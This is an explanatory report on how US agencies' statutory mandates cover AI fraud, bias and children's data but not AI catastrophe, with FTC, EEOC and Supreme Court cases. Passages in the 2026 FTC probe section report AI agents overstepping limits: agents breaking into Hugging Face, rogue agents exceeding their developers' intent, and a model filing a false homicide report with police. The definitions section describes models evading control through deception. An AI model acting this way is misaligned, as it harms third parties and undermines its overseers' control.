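# Regulators' legal mandates and the missing agency for AI catastrophe

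## What a regulator's mandate is and what counts as AI catastrophe

A regulator is a public body that supervises private conduct. Its statutory mandate is the authority a legislature has given it, which sets whom it may regulate, over what harms and with which tools. Most US mandates that bear on artificial intelligence are older than the technology. Congress had outlawed deceptive business practices, discrimination in hiring and lending, and some misuses of personal data long before anyone trained a large language model, so several agencies could act as soon as AI systems became involved in those wrongs. No US agency had a comparable law aimed at AI systems that help someone build a biological weapon or that escape human control. The mandate gap is the difference between harms that some agency has power over and harms that none does. It offers a simple explanation of why public bodies acted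 on AI fraud and bias but not on AI catastrophe, though how good that explanation is depends on what each law permits.

### Where an agency's power comes from

Congress creates an agency, or gives an existing one a new task, by passing an enabling statute, and the agency has only the powers Congress gives it. The usual authority for this is *Louisiana Public Service Comm'n v. FCC*, a 1986 U.S. Supreme Court decision about telephone accounting. The Federal Communications Commission wanted state regulators to follow its method of writing down the value of telephone equipment. Its defenders argued that the states' methods would discourage investment and so damage the national network. The Court answered that Congress had denied the commission jurisdiction over service within a state, and that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers some. Nor may an agency give itself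 power because it thinks the result would be good policy.

Tobacco is the harder case, because nobody on the U.S. Supreme Court doubted that the danger was enormous. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had disclaimed any authority over tobacco since its founding, but in 1996 it claimed that its power over "drugs" and "devices" covered cigarettes. Justice O'Connor's opinion in *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000) opens with the thousands of premature deaths that tobacco causes each year. The Court nevertheless ruled against the FDA, holding that an agency's power must rest on a valid grant from Congress, however important the issue. The justices found no such grant in 35 years of tobacco legislation, according to the case summary *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* by Tobacco Control Laws, a legal database. Congress gave the FDA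 this authority by statute in 2009, although cigarettes were no more deadly by then.

### Five questions to ask of any power

Knowing that an agency "has authority" over something settles very little. Five questions get at what the authority is worth:

1. Whom does the law cover?
2. Which harm brings it into play?
3. Does the power work before the harm or only after it?
4. What information can the agency demand?
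5. What can the agency order?

The FDA's mandate over new drugs is unusually strong. The law covers anyone who wants to sell a new drug across state lines. It targets medicines that injure people or do not work; a case brief from the LSU Law Center describes the mandate as assuring that drugs and devices in interstate commerce are safe and effective. The FDA can act before harm occurs, because no company may sell a new drug until the agency approves it, a requirement that lawyers call preclearance. Companies must also file with the agency before they first test a drug on people, and the agency can halt the trial. They must hand over their trial results and manufacturing details, admit inspectors to their factories and report side effects once the drug is on sale. The FDA can refuse or withdraw approval, require warnings, or ask a court to seize the goods.

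Few regulators have all of these powers. Without the power to act before sale, the FDA could only pursue the makers of bad medicines after patients had fallen ill. That may be tolerable when harms are small and repeated, but it is much less useful against a harm that happens once.

### Statutes, rules, guidance, cases and orders

The instruments governments use to deal with AI differ in who can make them, whom they bind and how easy they are to undo, but news coverage tends to call them all "regulation".

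| Instrument | Who makes it | Whom it binds | What undoes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or over a veto | Everyone it covers, the agency included | A later statute, an expiry date in the text, or a court ruling that it breaches the Constitution |
| Legislative rule | An agency, under power that a statute delegates, normally after public notice and comment | Everyone it covers | A new rule, normally after another round of notice and comment; a court; Congress |
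| Guidance | An agency, as its published reading of existing law | No one | The agency's own withdrawal, with no public comment |
| Enforcement action | An agency, against a named defendant, in court or before its own tribunal | That defendant | The agency drops the case or changes the order, or a court reverses it |
| Executive order | The president, using powers from the Constitution or a statute | Executive agencies | The same president or a later one; a court; Congress |

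Legislative rules take a long time to make and to repeal. The Clean Power Plan, a 2015 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on carbon dioxide from power plants, was in dispute under three administrations and never took effect. Dozens of parties, including 27 states, challenged it on the day the EPA issued it, and the Supreme Court suspended it in 2016. A new administration repealed it in 2019 and replaced it with a weaker rule. An appeals court threw out both the repeal and the replacement in January 2021, and the next administration then asked that court not to reinstate the original rule.

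President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in 2023, directing the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing powerful AI models. A president cannot create new powers over private firms by executive order, so the order had to rely on an existing power. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, traces the reporting requirement to the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information for national defence. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which required no notice, comment or vote. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) surveyed the field for the state's governor that June, after the order had been revoked.

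### Two limits on stretching old statutes

An agency that faces a new danger without a new law will look for authority to act in its existing laws. Two Supreme Court decisions have narrowed the authority it can claim from them.

The earlier decision, the U.S. Supreme Court's *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022), concerned the same Clean Power Plan. Section 111 of the Clean Air Act lets the EPA set emission limits for existing power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction" available. Until 2015 the agency had always taken this to mean equipment or practices that make a plant run more cleanly. In the Clean Power Plan it also counted a shift of generation from coal to gas and renewables as a "system", and projected that coal's share of the nation's electricity could fall from 38% in 2014 to 27% by 2030. Six of the nine justices rejected that reading. Chief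 Justice Roberts wrote that the word "system" is an "empty vessel" without its context. The majority applied the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming a power of extraordinary economic and political significance to point to "clear congressional authorization", not just a plausible reading of the statute.

Several facts weakened the EPA's case. It relied on an old provision that it had seldom used and that Congress had meant as a gap filler. Congress had considered similar carbon programmes many times and declined to pass them. The EPA admitted that electricity transmission lay outside its traditional expertise. The agency's past restraint also hurt it, because the U.S. Supreme Court treats an agency's long failure to claim a power as evidence that it never had that power. This is a problem for any regulator that waits until a danger is plain before it claims jurisdiction.

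Roberts presented the ruling as following earlier cases, including the tobacco case and two from the COVID-19 pandemic. In those two, the Court had stopped the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from suspending evictions nationwide and the workplace safety agency from imposing a vaccine-or-test rule on 84 million people. It ruled against both agencies even though their mandates touched on health and people were dying in large numbers. Roberts allowed, as the legal reporter Amy Howe recounted, that the EPA's cap might be a sensible answer to "the crisis of the day", but he left a decision of that size to Congress or to an agency that Congress had expressly authorized to make it.

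Lawyers disagree about how new this was and how far it goes. Justice Kagan argued in dissent that the earlier cases had been ordinary readings of statutes, and the Congressional Research Service (2022) confirms that the Court had never before used the doctrine's name in a majority opinion. The Cato Institute commentary *West Virginia v. EPA* supports the majority's suspicion of applying old statutes in new ways but criticizes Roberts for giving lower courts little guidance on when a question counts as major. An agency therefore cannot be sure in advance which test a court will apply to its rule.

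The second decision changed who settles an unclear statute. Under the Chevron doctrine, which dated from 1984, a court had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of a statute that was silent or ambiguous on the precise question, even if the judges would have read the words differently. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ended this doctrine and held that judges must use their independent judgment. They may still learn from an agency's view, particularly where it rests on facts within the agency's expertise, but they may not defer to it just because the text is ambiguous. The justices thought deference least appropriate where the ambiguity concerns the scope of the agency's own power. Dewey and Jenks (2024), writing for Harvard's environmental law programme, saw the end of the doctrine as part of a wider effort by the Court to limit what federal agencies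 can do for public health and safety.

The effect of *Loper Bright* is more limited than it may appear. The Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016, and older rulings that relied on the doctrine still stand. Congress can also still write a statute that explicitly gives an agency discretion, and courts then check that the agency stays within its limits and reasons properly. *Loper Bright* therefore weakens a mandate that an agency has improvised from existing law more than one that Congress has granted explicitly.

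If a consumer protection agency sues a company for lying about what its chatbot can do, it is using its statute much as it has for decades, and neither ruling should hinder it much. If it instead announced, under the same statute, that nobody may train a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) without a licence, a court would owe no deference to that reading and would probably ask for clear authorization as well. The Institute for Law & AI looked for existing powers that might serve and concluded that they cannot supply full oversight of such models. It declined to estimate the odds of a successful legal challenge to any particular use of these powers because too much would depend on the details.

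### Present harm, catastrophe and loss of control

Present harm is harm that AI already does to identifiable people, such as when a lender's scoring model rejects applicants because of their race or a scammer clones a voice and empties someone's account. The older statutes suit these cases because each has a victim, a defendant and an injury that a court can measure.

AI catastrophe means mass death or comparable damage from AI-enabled weapons or from loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) covers similar dangers, focusing on models that could cause serious physical harm or disrupt key functions of society on a global scale. Its examples include a model that lets a non-expert design and make a biological or chemical weapon, and a model that evades human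 control by deceiving people. The paper acknowledged that its definition of such models was too imprecise to regulate by, and that nobody had settled what counts as "sufficiently dangerous".

Bommasani and colleagues noted that experts disagree about the probability of severe and irreversible harm from AI. They argued that policymakers should still weigh simulations, tests and historical comparisons, as well as injuries that have already happened. Many older statutes leave less room for evidence about possible future harm because they require an agency to prove what a particular defendant did.

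Some harms don't fit neatly into one category. Loss of control describes the cause of a harm rather than its scale, so it need not be catastrophic. If an AI agent deletes one firm's records and its operators cannot halt it, they have lost control, but the damage is modest and the firm could sue. A cyberattack that uses AI to shut down a hospital has identifiable victims and may break existing criminal law, but the same attack on every hospital in a country might count as a catastrophe. Mass disinformation, which Anderljung and colleagues also listed among the dangerous capabilities, may kill nobody and harm no identifiable person. They expected sector-specific rules to miss part of the severe risk because developers release one general-purpose model into many sectors at once.

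### The mandate explanation as four predictions

The mandate explanation is that public bodies acted on present AI harms and not on catastrophe because their statutory mandates covered only present harms. This loose version is hard to refute, since a lawyer can nearly always find a gap in a statute after the fact. Four predictions about the years from 2019 to 2026 make it testable.

1. Agencies with mandates act first. The earliest binding action on AI should come from bodies whose statutes already covered the harm. An agency that had clear power and sat on it for years would count against the explanation.
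2. Bodies without mandates do not compel. They may test models, publish advice and ask companies for cooperation, but no company should face a binding order from them.
3. Action starts when a legislature grants a mandate. The date of the grant should matter more than the date of a scandal or a scientific warning.
4. A change of leadership alone changes little. New officials who inherit the same statutes should behave much as the old ones did.

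Inaction on catastrophe could also have causes other than agencies' mandates. Officials may doubt the danger, companies may lobby effectively, or a president may prefer light regulation. The order in which agencies acted will not clearly distinguish these explanations from the mandate explanation. The timing of new mandates is also hard to interpret, because legislatures tend to grant powers when the political will to use them already exists, so action that follows a grant may result as much from that will as from the law. Changes of leadership are a better test, because if an agency reverses course under an unamended statute, its mandate cannot be the reason.

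## The Federal Trade Commission's powers over deception, unfairness and children's data

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law against most American businesses. Its main consumer protection power comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which Congress amended in 1938 to outlaw "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Section 5 covers for-profit companies, except banks, airlines and a few others with their own regulators, and excludes most nonprofit organisations. The big AI developers sell their models through for-profit companies, so Section 5 usually covers them. The FTC is limited more by what counts as a violation and what it can do about one.

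### Deception and unfairness

The FTC set out its test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC need not prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money. If a developer advertised that outside experts test each of its models for knowledge of weapons before release, and no such tests took place, the FTC could sue whether or not a model ever helped anyone build a weapon.

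Unfairness is the broader power, since it needs no false statement. The agency used it so freely in the 1970s, at one point proposing to ban television advertising to young children, that Congress cut back its authority in 1980. The FTC adopted a narrower test the same year, and in 1994 Congress wrote that test into the Act as section 5(n). The agency may call a practice unfair only if:

1. the practice causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers;
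2. consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves; and
3. benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

Substantial injury usually means lost money or a danger to health and safety. A small loss to each of many people or a significant risk of concrete harm can also be enough. Section 5(n) also bars the FTC from relying mainly on public policy, so the agency cannot condemn a practice just because it thinks society would be better off without it.

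### Information orders, fines and children's data

When the FTC suspects a violation, it can send a civil investigative demand, a kind of subpoena for documents, written answers or testimony. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act also lets the agency order a company to file a special report on its business without suspecting it of a violation. A company may petition the FTC to narrow or cancel such an order, as National Law Review's *Federal Trade Commission Issues New 6(b) Orders* explains. If a company refuses to answer, the FTC can sue it and seek penalties if the refusal continues.

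In January 2024 the FTC used Section 6(b) orders to study deals between cloud providers and AI developers, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, and gave the companies 45 days to respond. In October 2026 it sent another set of orders to nine companies that may use personal data to set individual prices or pay. National Law Review's *FTC Launches Personalized Pricing and Compensation 6(b) Study* reports that most of the requests cover the period since January 2023, and that the documents requested include material in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The FTC could probably ask a developer equally detailed questions about how it tests its models for weapons knowledge, but the answers alone would not oblige the developer to change anything.

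The FTC has limited power to obtain fines and refunds. It cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5 itself. Normally it must first obtain an order, and it can seek a fine only if the company breaks that order. It can seek a fine without a prior order if the company knowingly broke an FTC rule, knew that the FTC had already condemned the same practice in a contested case, or broke another statute that carries penalties. The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) mentions civil penalties as a possible result of an FTC investigation, but the agency would have to use one of these routes to get them. Refunds became harder to win in 2021, when the Supreme Court held unanimously in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the provision the agency had long used to recover consumers' money in federal court did not authorise it to do so.

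Congress could authorize the FTC to fine companies for first violations. The FTC could also write a rule on AI and fine companies that knowingly break it, but Congress has made such rulemaking slow. The agency must have reason to believe that the practice it wants to regulate is widespread, and it must offer an informal hearing at which interested parties may be able to cross-examine witnesses.

Children's data is an exception, because Congress allowed the FTC to seek penalties for a first violation. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) covers commercial websites and online services that are aimed at children under 13, or whose operators know they are collecting personal information from one. Operators must tell parents what they collect and obtain verifiable consent first. They must also protect the data, let parents have it deleted and keep it no longer than they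 need it. In 2025 the maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation. The FTC settled with Amazon for $25 million in 2023, after alleging that the company had kept children's voice recordings from its Alexa assistant indefinitely and had failed to honour parents' requests to delete them.

The FTC revised its COPPA rule in 2025. An operator that wants to disclose a child's data to another company for training AI now generally needs a separate consent from the parent. At his Senate hearing for a seat on the commission, Chris Mufarrige, who runs the agency's consumer protection work, said that Google might have broken laws including COPPA by giving its search engine AI features that users cannot turn off, as Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires* reported. But COPPA is about data, so an operator whose chatbot gives a 12-year-old dangerous advice does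 not breach it if the operator has handled the child's information properly.

### Rite Aid

The FTC applied the unfairness test to an AI system in its case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, announced in December 2023. Between 2012 and 2020, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of its stores to identify people it suspected of shoplifting or other misconduct. With two contractors, it built a database of tens of thousands of images, many of them poor-quality shots from security cameras or employees' phones. When the software found a supposed match, it alerted store staff. Employees then followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police.

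Many of the matches were wrong. The FTC alleged that the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single image in the database over five days, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. Staff stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl because of a false match. False alerts were more likely in stores in mostly Black and Asian neighbourhoods than in mostly white ones.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from facial recognition, not that the technology itself is unlawful. It said the company failed to test the system's accuracy before using it, keep poor-quality images out of the database, train staff properly or track how often alerts were false. These allegations fit section 5(n) well. Humiliation in front of other shoppers, a search or a wrongful call to the police is a real injury, and customers could hardly avoid it when Rite Aid did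 not tell them about the cameras and discouraged employees from revealing them. Better testing would not have deprived the public of any significant benefit. The agency also accused Rite Aid of violating a 2010 data-security order.

Rite Aid disputed the allegations but agreed to a settlement, which included no fine. The order banned the company from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any models or algorithms it had developed from them. If Rite Aid uses another automated biometric system, it must test the system, tell the people it enrols, and shut the system down if it cannot control the risks to them.

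The order is demanding and looks much like safety regulation, but it bound only one company, which had already stopped using the technology in July 2020, almost three and a half years before the FTC announced the case. Other retailers could treat the complaint as a warning, but they were not obliged to run the same tests.

### Deleted models and false claims

The order to delete algorithms had a precedent in the FTC's January 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo-storage company. Everalbum had told users that it would not apply facial recognition to their photos unless they switched the feature on. The FTC alleged that, for most users outside a few places with stricter privacy laws, the feature was on by default and they could not turn it off until April 2019. The company had also combined faces from users' photos with public datasets to develop recognition technology, and had kept the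 photos of people who closed their accounts after promising to delete them. The settlement required Everalbum to delete those photos, the facial data it held without consent, and every facial recognition model or algorithm it had built with users' photos.

Model deletion matters because a company could otherwise give up the data and keep what it learned from them. The order is also a rare example of a US regulator requiring a firm to destroy an AI model. The FTC could require this because Everalbum had obtained the material by deceiving its users, regardless of how dangerous the model was. The agency would not have had this basis for ordering the deletion of a much more capable system trained on lawfully obtained text.

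Most of the FTC's other AI cases have concerned sellers' claims about their products. In September 2024 the agency announced five of them together as Operation AI Comply. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human one. The company agreed to pay $193,000. Three involved businesses that promised buyers an income from online shops supposedly run with AI. The fifth was against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

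The FTC kept bringing such cases after its leadership changed in January 2025. That April it announced a settlement with Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The agency said independent testing had found the tool 53% accurate on general-purpose writing. These cases require no new legal theory, since an inflated accuracy figure is deceptive in the same way as an inflated fuel-economy figure.

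### Companion chatbots

Chatbots that act as friends or confidants raise harder questions, because the injury may be psychological and may come from a conversation that no one at the company wrote. The FTC began by sending orders for information under Section 6(b) to seven companies on September 11, 2025: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Axios' *OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI face chatbot scrutiny from FTC* (2025) described the subject as the negative effects of chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC asked how the companies test for these effects before and after release, how they make money from users' attention, and how they enforce their age limits.

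Studies of this kind often lead to investigations and lawsuits, but states took OpenAI to court before the FTC did. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* noted that eight state attorneys general sued the company on October 14, 2026, alleging that it had misled users, including children, about the safety of ChatGPT. They relied on consumer protection laws, which in most states resemble Section 5. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson had told Reuters in September that companies should answer for the harm their chatbots do.

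### How far Section 5 could stretch

The FTC can most easily address catastrophic risk through its authority over deception. If a developer says that its safeguards stop a model from helping with biological weapons when it knows they do not, the claim may well be misleading and material to the businesses that buy access. The agency could act before anyone was harmed. But the remedy would be limited, because a company can usually comply with a deception order by correcting the claim. If a company promised nothing about weapons, the FTC may have no statement to challenge.

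The FTC's power over unfair practices could cover the danger itself, because section 5(n) includes practices that are "likely" to cause substantial injury. The FTC applied the unfairness test to a rare but grave danger in 1984, when it found that International Harvester had acted unfairly by failing to warn farmers that hot fuel could spurt out of its tractors when they opened the tank. This happened with very few tractors, but one person had died and eleven others had suffered burns. A company can also be liable when someone else directly causes the harm. In *FTC v. Neovi* (2010), a federal appeals court upheld a finding of unfairness against a website that let people print cheques without properly checking that they controlled the account. Fraudsters wrote the bad cheques, but the company had built the tool and knew about the fraud. A court would not have to extend this reasoning far to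 cover a developer whose model gives a stranger instructions for a weapon.

The tractor fires and bad cheques had already happened, but the case against LabMD, a small medical laboratory in Atlanta, tested what the FTC could do without proof of actual misuse. Someone in LabMD's billing department had installed file-sharing software, which exposed a file with the personal details of about 9,300 patients. A security firm found the file, tried to sell LabMD its services and, when LabMD declined, passed the information to the FTC. The agency filed a complaint in 2013. Its own administrative judge dismissed the case because the staff had shown only that injury was possible. The commissioners overruled him in 2016, partly because they held that a practice can be "likely" to cause substantial injury when the chance is low but the injury would be large.

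That reading would suit catastrophic risk well, since the worry is about outcomes that may be improbable but would be terrible. But when the appeals court suspended the order later in 2016, it wrote that it did not read "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. Its final decision, *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), did not decide that question. It struck down the order because the FTC had told LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security programme without saying what the company must do or stop doing. The judges held that no court could enforce such a command, because neither the company nor a judge could tell when LabMD had broken it.

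The FTC has written more specific security orders since then, including the detailed Rite Aid order. Specific orders would be harder to write for loss of control, because nobody has settled which safeguards would be sufficient. An order to keep an AI system "reasonably under control" would be vague in the same way as the LabMD order. An order not to run hacking tests on a system with a live internet connection would be specific enough, but it would address one known mistake and might not prevent the next one. *LabMD* binds courts in only three states, but a company can seek review wherever it does business, so a national AI developer could take its case to the same appeals court.

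Critics call Section 5 an awkward tool for weapons risks, and its wording gives them some support. Section 5(n) refers to injury "to consumers", whereas a pathogen would kill people whether or not they had used the product. The FTC might answer that it has never required victims to be paying customers. In the LabMD case, for example, the patients had mostly dealt with their doctors, not the laboratory. But the third part of the test would require the agency to weigh a disputed probability of disaster against the benefits of a model with millions of users. The agency has no laboratory for biological weapons research and no long record of such judgments. If it tried to turn the result into a general condition for releasing models, it would also run into the limits the Supreme Court set in *West Virginia v. EPA*.

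### The 2026 probe of AI laboratories

The FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026, that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. A senior official told Reuters that the probe was industry-wide (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, BNN Bloomberg, 2026). Reuters called it the first official US regulatory action on rogue AI agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves and go beyond what their developers intended. The official said the FTC would also seek information from METR, a research group that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to analyse safety incidents.

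The FTC opened the investigation over the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person with knowledge of the inquiry, who said its first steps came before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. The article gives the legal basis as the ban on unfair and deceptive practices and says the FTC would probably look at consumer harm from rogue systems. The agency had already used the same statute to question OpenAI in 2023, under President Biden, when it sent the company a 20-page letter asking about its security practices, handling of personal data and model development.

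The FTC followed with formal demands to Anthropic and OpenAI on October 14. Curi (2026) reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* that each company received more than 50 pages of requests. According to one unnamed source, the requests covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. An FTC spokesperson later confirmed the subpoenas and said they concerned possible consumer protection violations. On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Curi (2026) gave no names in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, but a spokesperson told her that individuals at other AI companies had received similar demands.

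The request for marketing materials and privacy policies suggests that the FTC is comparing what the companies promised with what they did, which would support a deception case. The questions about safeguards fit an unfairness case better. For that, the agency may struggle to identify injured consumers, since the best-known incidents involved a technology company and government websites. In another incident, an Anthropic model sent a false homicide report to the Philadelphia police. An unfairness case is still possible, because the FTC sometimes treats small businesses as consumers and a breach could expose the data of a platform's users.

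At a Reuters event in September, Ferguson objected to "anthropomorphizing" AI tools and argued that developers who instruct agents in a hacking test should be liable if the agents hack someone. On this view, liability depends mainly on what the company told its system to do, and much less on whether anyone could still have stopped it. This is a workable basis for a consumer case, but it would be of little use against loss of control, where the developer gave no such instruction.

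Ferguson does not seem to be looking for a way to halt AI development. In early September he said there were already plenty of laws to govern AI. ChannelNews' *La FTC ouvre une enquête sur OpenAI, Anthropic et les laboratoires d'IA* reports that a senior FTC official told the *New York Post* that nothing in the investigation should get in the way of an American victory in the race for superintelligence, and that the agency was not telling the laboratories to stop. Ferguson also co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI.

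As of November 4, the FTC had announced no formal action against either company and no date for the testimony, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Anthropic warned investors in its stock market listing documents that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change the design of its models.

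## Employment and credit discrimination law applied to algorithms

On April 25, 2023, four federal bodies issued a joint statement on AI: the FTC; the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces the law against job discrimination; the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces most federal law on consumer lending; and the Justice Department's civil rights division. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems*, by Chopra, Clarke and colleagues, held that existing "legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems", as quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Federal Agencies Issue Joint Statement on Potential for Unlawful Bias and Discrimination* (2023). It created no new rules. In the announcement published by the CFPB (2023), EEOC chair Charlotte Burrows promised to use her agency's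 enforcement powers where necessary to keep AI from becoming "a high-tech pathway to discrimination".

Employment and credit discrimination laws apply to algorithms because the statutes prohibit certain decisions, whatever tool an employer or lender uses to make them. An employer may not reject women because they are women, whether a manager or a program makes the decision.

### The EEOC's powers over hiring

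Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers with at least 15 workers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 (ADEA) protects people aged 40 and over, and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA) protects people with disabilities. The three laws also apply to employment agencies and to an employer's agents.

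The EEOC usually acts after someone files a charge of discrimination, although a commissioner can file one too. It can then subpoena records relevant to the charge. It cannot order a private employer to pay anyone or to stop using a hiring tool. It must first try to settle, and if that fails, it can ask a federal court for an order. Employers don't need the EEOC's approval to start using a tool. Congress also did not let the agency write rules with the force of law on what counts as discrimination under Title VII, so it relies on guidelines.

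Discrimination can take the form of disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, or disparate impact, which is the unequal effect of a neutral practice on a protected group, intended or not. Mondaq's *EEOC Issues Directive To Close All Pending Charges Alleging Only Disparate Impact* (2025) traces disparate impact to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court decision. Duke Power required a certain level of education or a passing test score for its better-paid departments. The Court found this unlawful because of its effect on Black workers and because the company had not shown that the requirements measured ability to do the work. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991.

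Disparate impact matters more for algorithms than it did for most earlier hiring methods, because software can learn a bias that nobody intended. The Independent's *Civil rights agency drops a key tool used to investigate workplace discrimination* reports that Amazon abandoned a résumé-scanning tool after finding that it favoured men for technical jobs, partly because it compared candidates with the company's mostly male workforce. Bradford Kelley, a former chief counsel to a Republican EEOC commissioner, says in the same article that discrimination by AI systems is more likely to occur through disparate impact than to be intentional.

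### A screening tool with unequal pass rates

Suppose an employer's screening tool passes 60 of 200 men and 36 of 200 women to an interview. The pass rates are 30% and 18%, so the women's rate is 0.6 of the men's. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact. The tool would have had to pass 48 women to reach 0.8.

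The difference could still be luck. If men and women really had the same chance of passing, the best estimate of that chance would be the rate for everyone, which is 96 out of 400, or 0.24. The standard error, which measures how much the difference between the two pass rates would typically vary by chance, is then:

√(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.043

The actual difference is 0.12, or about 2.8 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, about once in 200 times. The Supreme Court suggested in a 1977 jury selection case that chance becomes a doubtful explanation beyond two or three standard deviations, and courts have since used this benchmark in employment cases.

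The two measures can give conflicting results. If a small firm passes 6 of 20 men and 4 of 20 women, the ratio is only 0.67, but the difference is less than one standard error and could easily be chance. If a large platform passes 30% of 20,000 men and 28% of 20,000 women, the ratio is 0.93, but the difference is 4.4 standard errors. The guidelines allow for both situations, so a ratio above 0.8 does not guarantee that a tool is lawful. Both calculations also need a record of many similar decisions, which nobody would have for an unprecedented catastrophe.

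Applicants who show unequal pass rates must normally also identify the particular practice that causes the difference. If they show that the parts of a process cannot be separated for analysis, a court may treat the whole process as one practice. This could help people challenging a machine-learning model whose inputs interact. Even then, the employer can defend the tool by proving that it is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".

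The tool might take points off for gaps in employment, which are more common among women in this pool because more of them left work to raise children. The employer might compare the scores of people it hired with their later performance. It will struggle to justify the penalty if people with gaps did the job just as well, but it has a much better defence if the scores predicted performance. The guidelines call for a formal study of this kind, known as validation, when a tool has an adverse impact.

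Even a validated tool can be unlawful if applicants identify an alternative that would serve the employer's needs with less disparity and the employer refuses to adopt it. If a version without the penalty predicts performance equally well and passes 56 men and 48 women, the ratio rises to 0.86 and the remaining difference is less than one standard error. An employer that knew this and kept the old version would probably lose. Developers can often train and compare several versions of a model cheaply, which makes alternatives easier to find than with paper tests. But the employer cannot add points to women's scores, because Title VII prohibits adjusting test results by sex or race.

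A court can order the employer to stop using the tool and to compensate applicants for lost wages. Title VII allows punitive damages and damages for distress only when the discrimination was intentional.

The four-fifths guideline may soon be rescinded. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. Its opinion, which would treat common hiring procedures as presumptively job-related, states the executive branch's legal position but does not bind courts. On October 16 the EEOC sent the White House a final rule to rescind the guidelines' interpretive parts, which probably include the advice on identifying adverse impact, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (2026). The EEOC planned to publish the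 rule in November and put it into effect in January 2027, so the guidelines still apply to private employers for now. Rescinding them would remove a familiar rule of thumb, but disparate-impact liability comes from Title VII itself, and only Congress or the courts can remove it.

### What the EEOC advised on AI

The EEOC published two documents on hiring software and took both down in January 2025. In the first, a May 2022 document on disability, the agency warned that video software that scores speech patterns might mark down someone with a speech impediment, and that a chatbot that rejects people with employment gaps might screen out someone who had stopped work for medical treatment. The ADA prohibits unjustified criteria that screen out even one individual because of a disability, so it does not require a statistical comparison in such cases. The EEOC advised employers to tell applicants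 how a tool would assess them and to offer another form of assessment to anyone who needed it.

In the second document, from May 2023, the agency applied Title VII to algorithms. It advised that the four-fifths rule was only a rule of thumb and that an employer could be liable for a tool it had bought, even if the vendor had wrongly assured it that the tool had no adverse impact. An employer might also be liable if it discovered a less discriminatory algorithm while developing its tool and did not adopt it. The guidance was not binding, but it showed employers how the agency would probably approach an investigation.

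### iTutorGroup and intentional discrimination

The EEOC did not need this arithmetic in *EEOC v. iTutorGroup*, filed in 2022, which led to its first settlement over automated hiring. iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. The software rejected more than 200 qualified applicants. It immediately rejected one woman who applied with her real date of birth, but the company offered her an interview when she submitted the same application with a later date of birth.

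The rule was disparate treatment under the ADEA because someone had written an age limit into it. If the software had ignored age but used a typing test that older people failed more often, the EEOC would have had to compare pass rates, and the company could have argued that the test was reasonable. The explicit age limit left little room for that defence.

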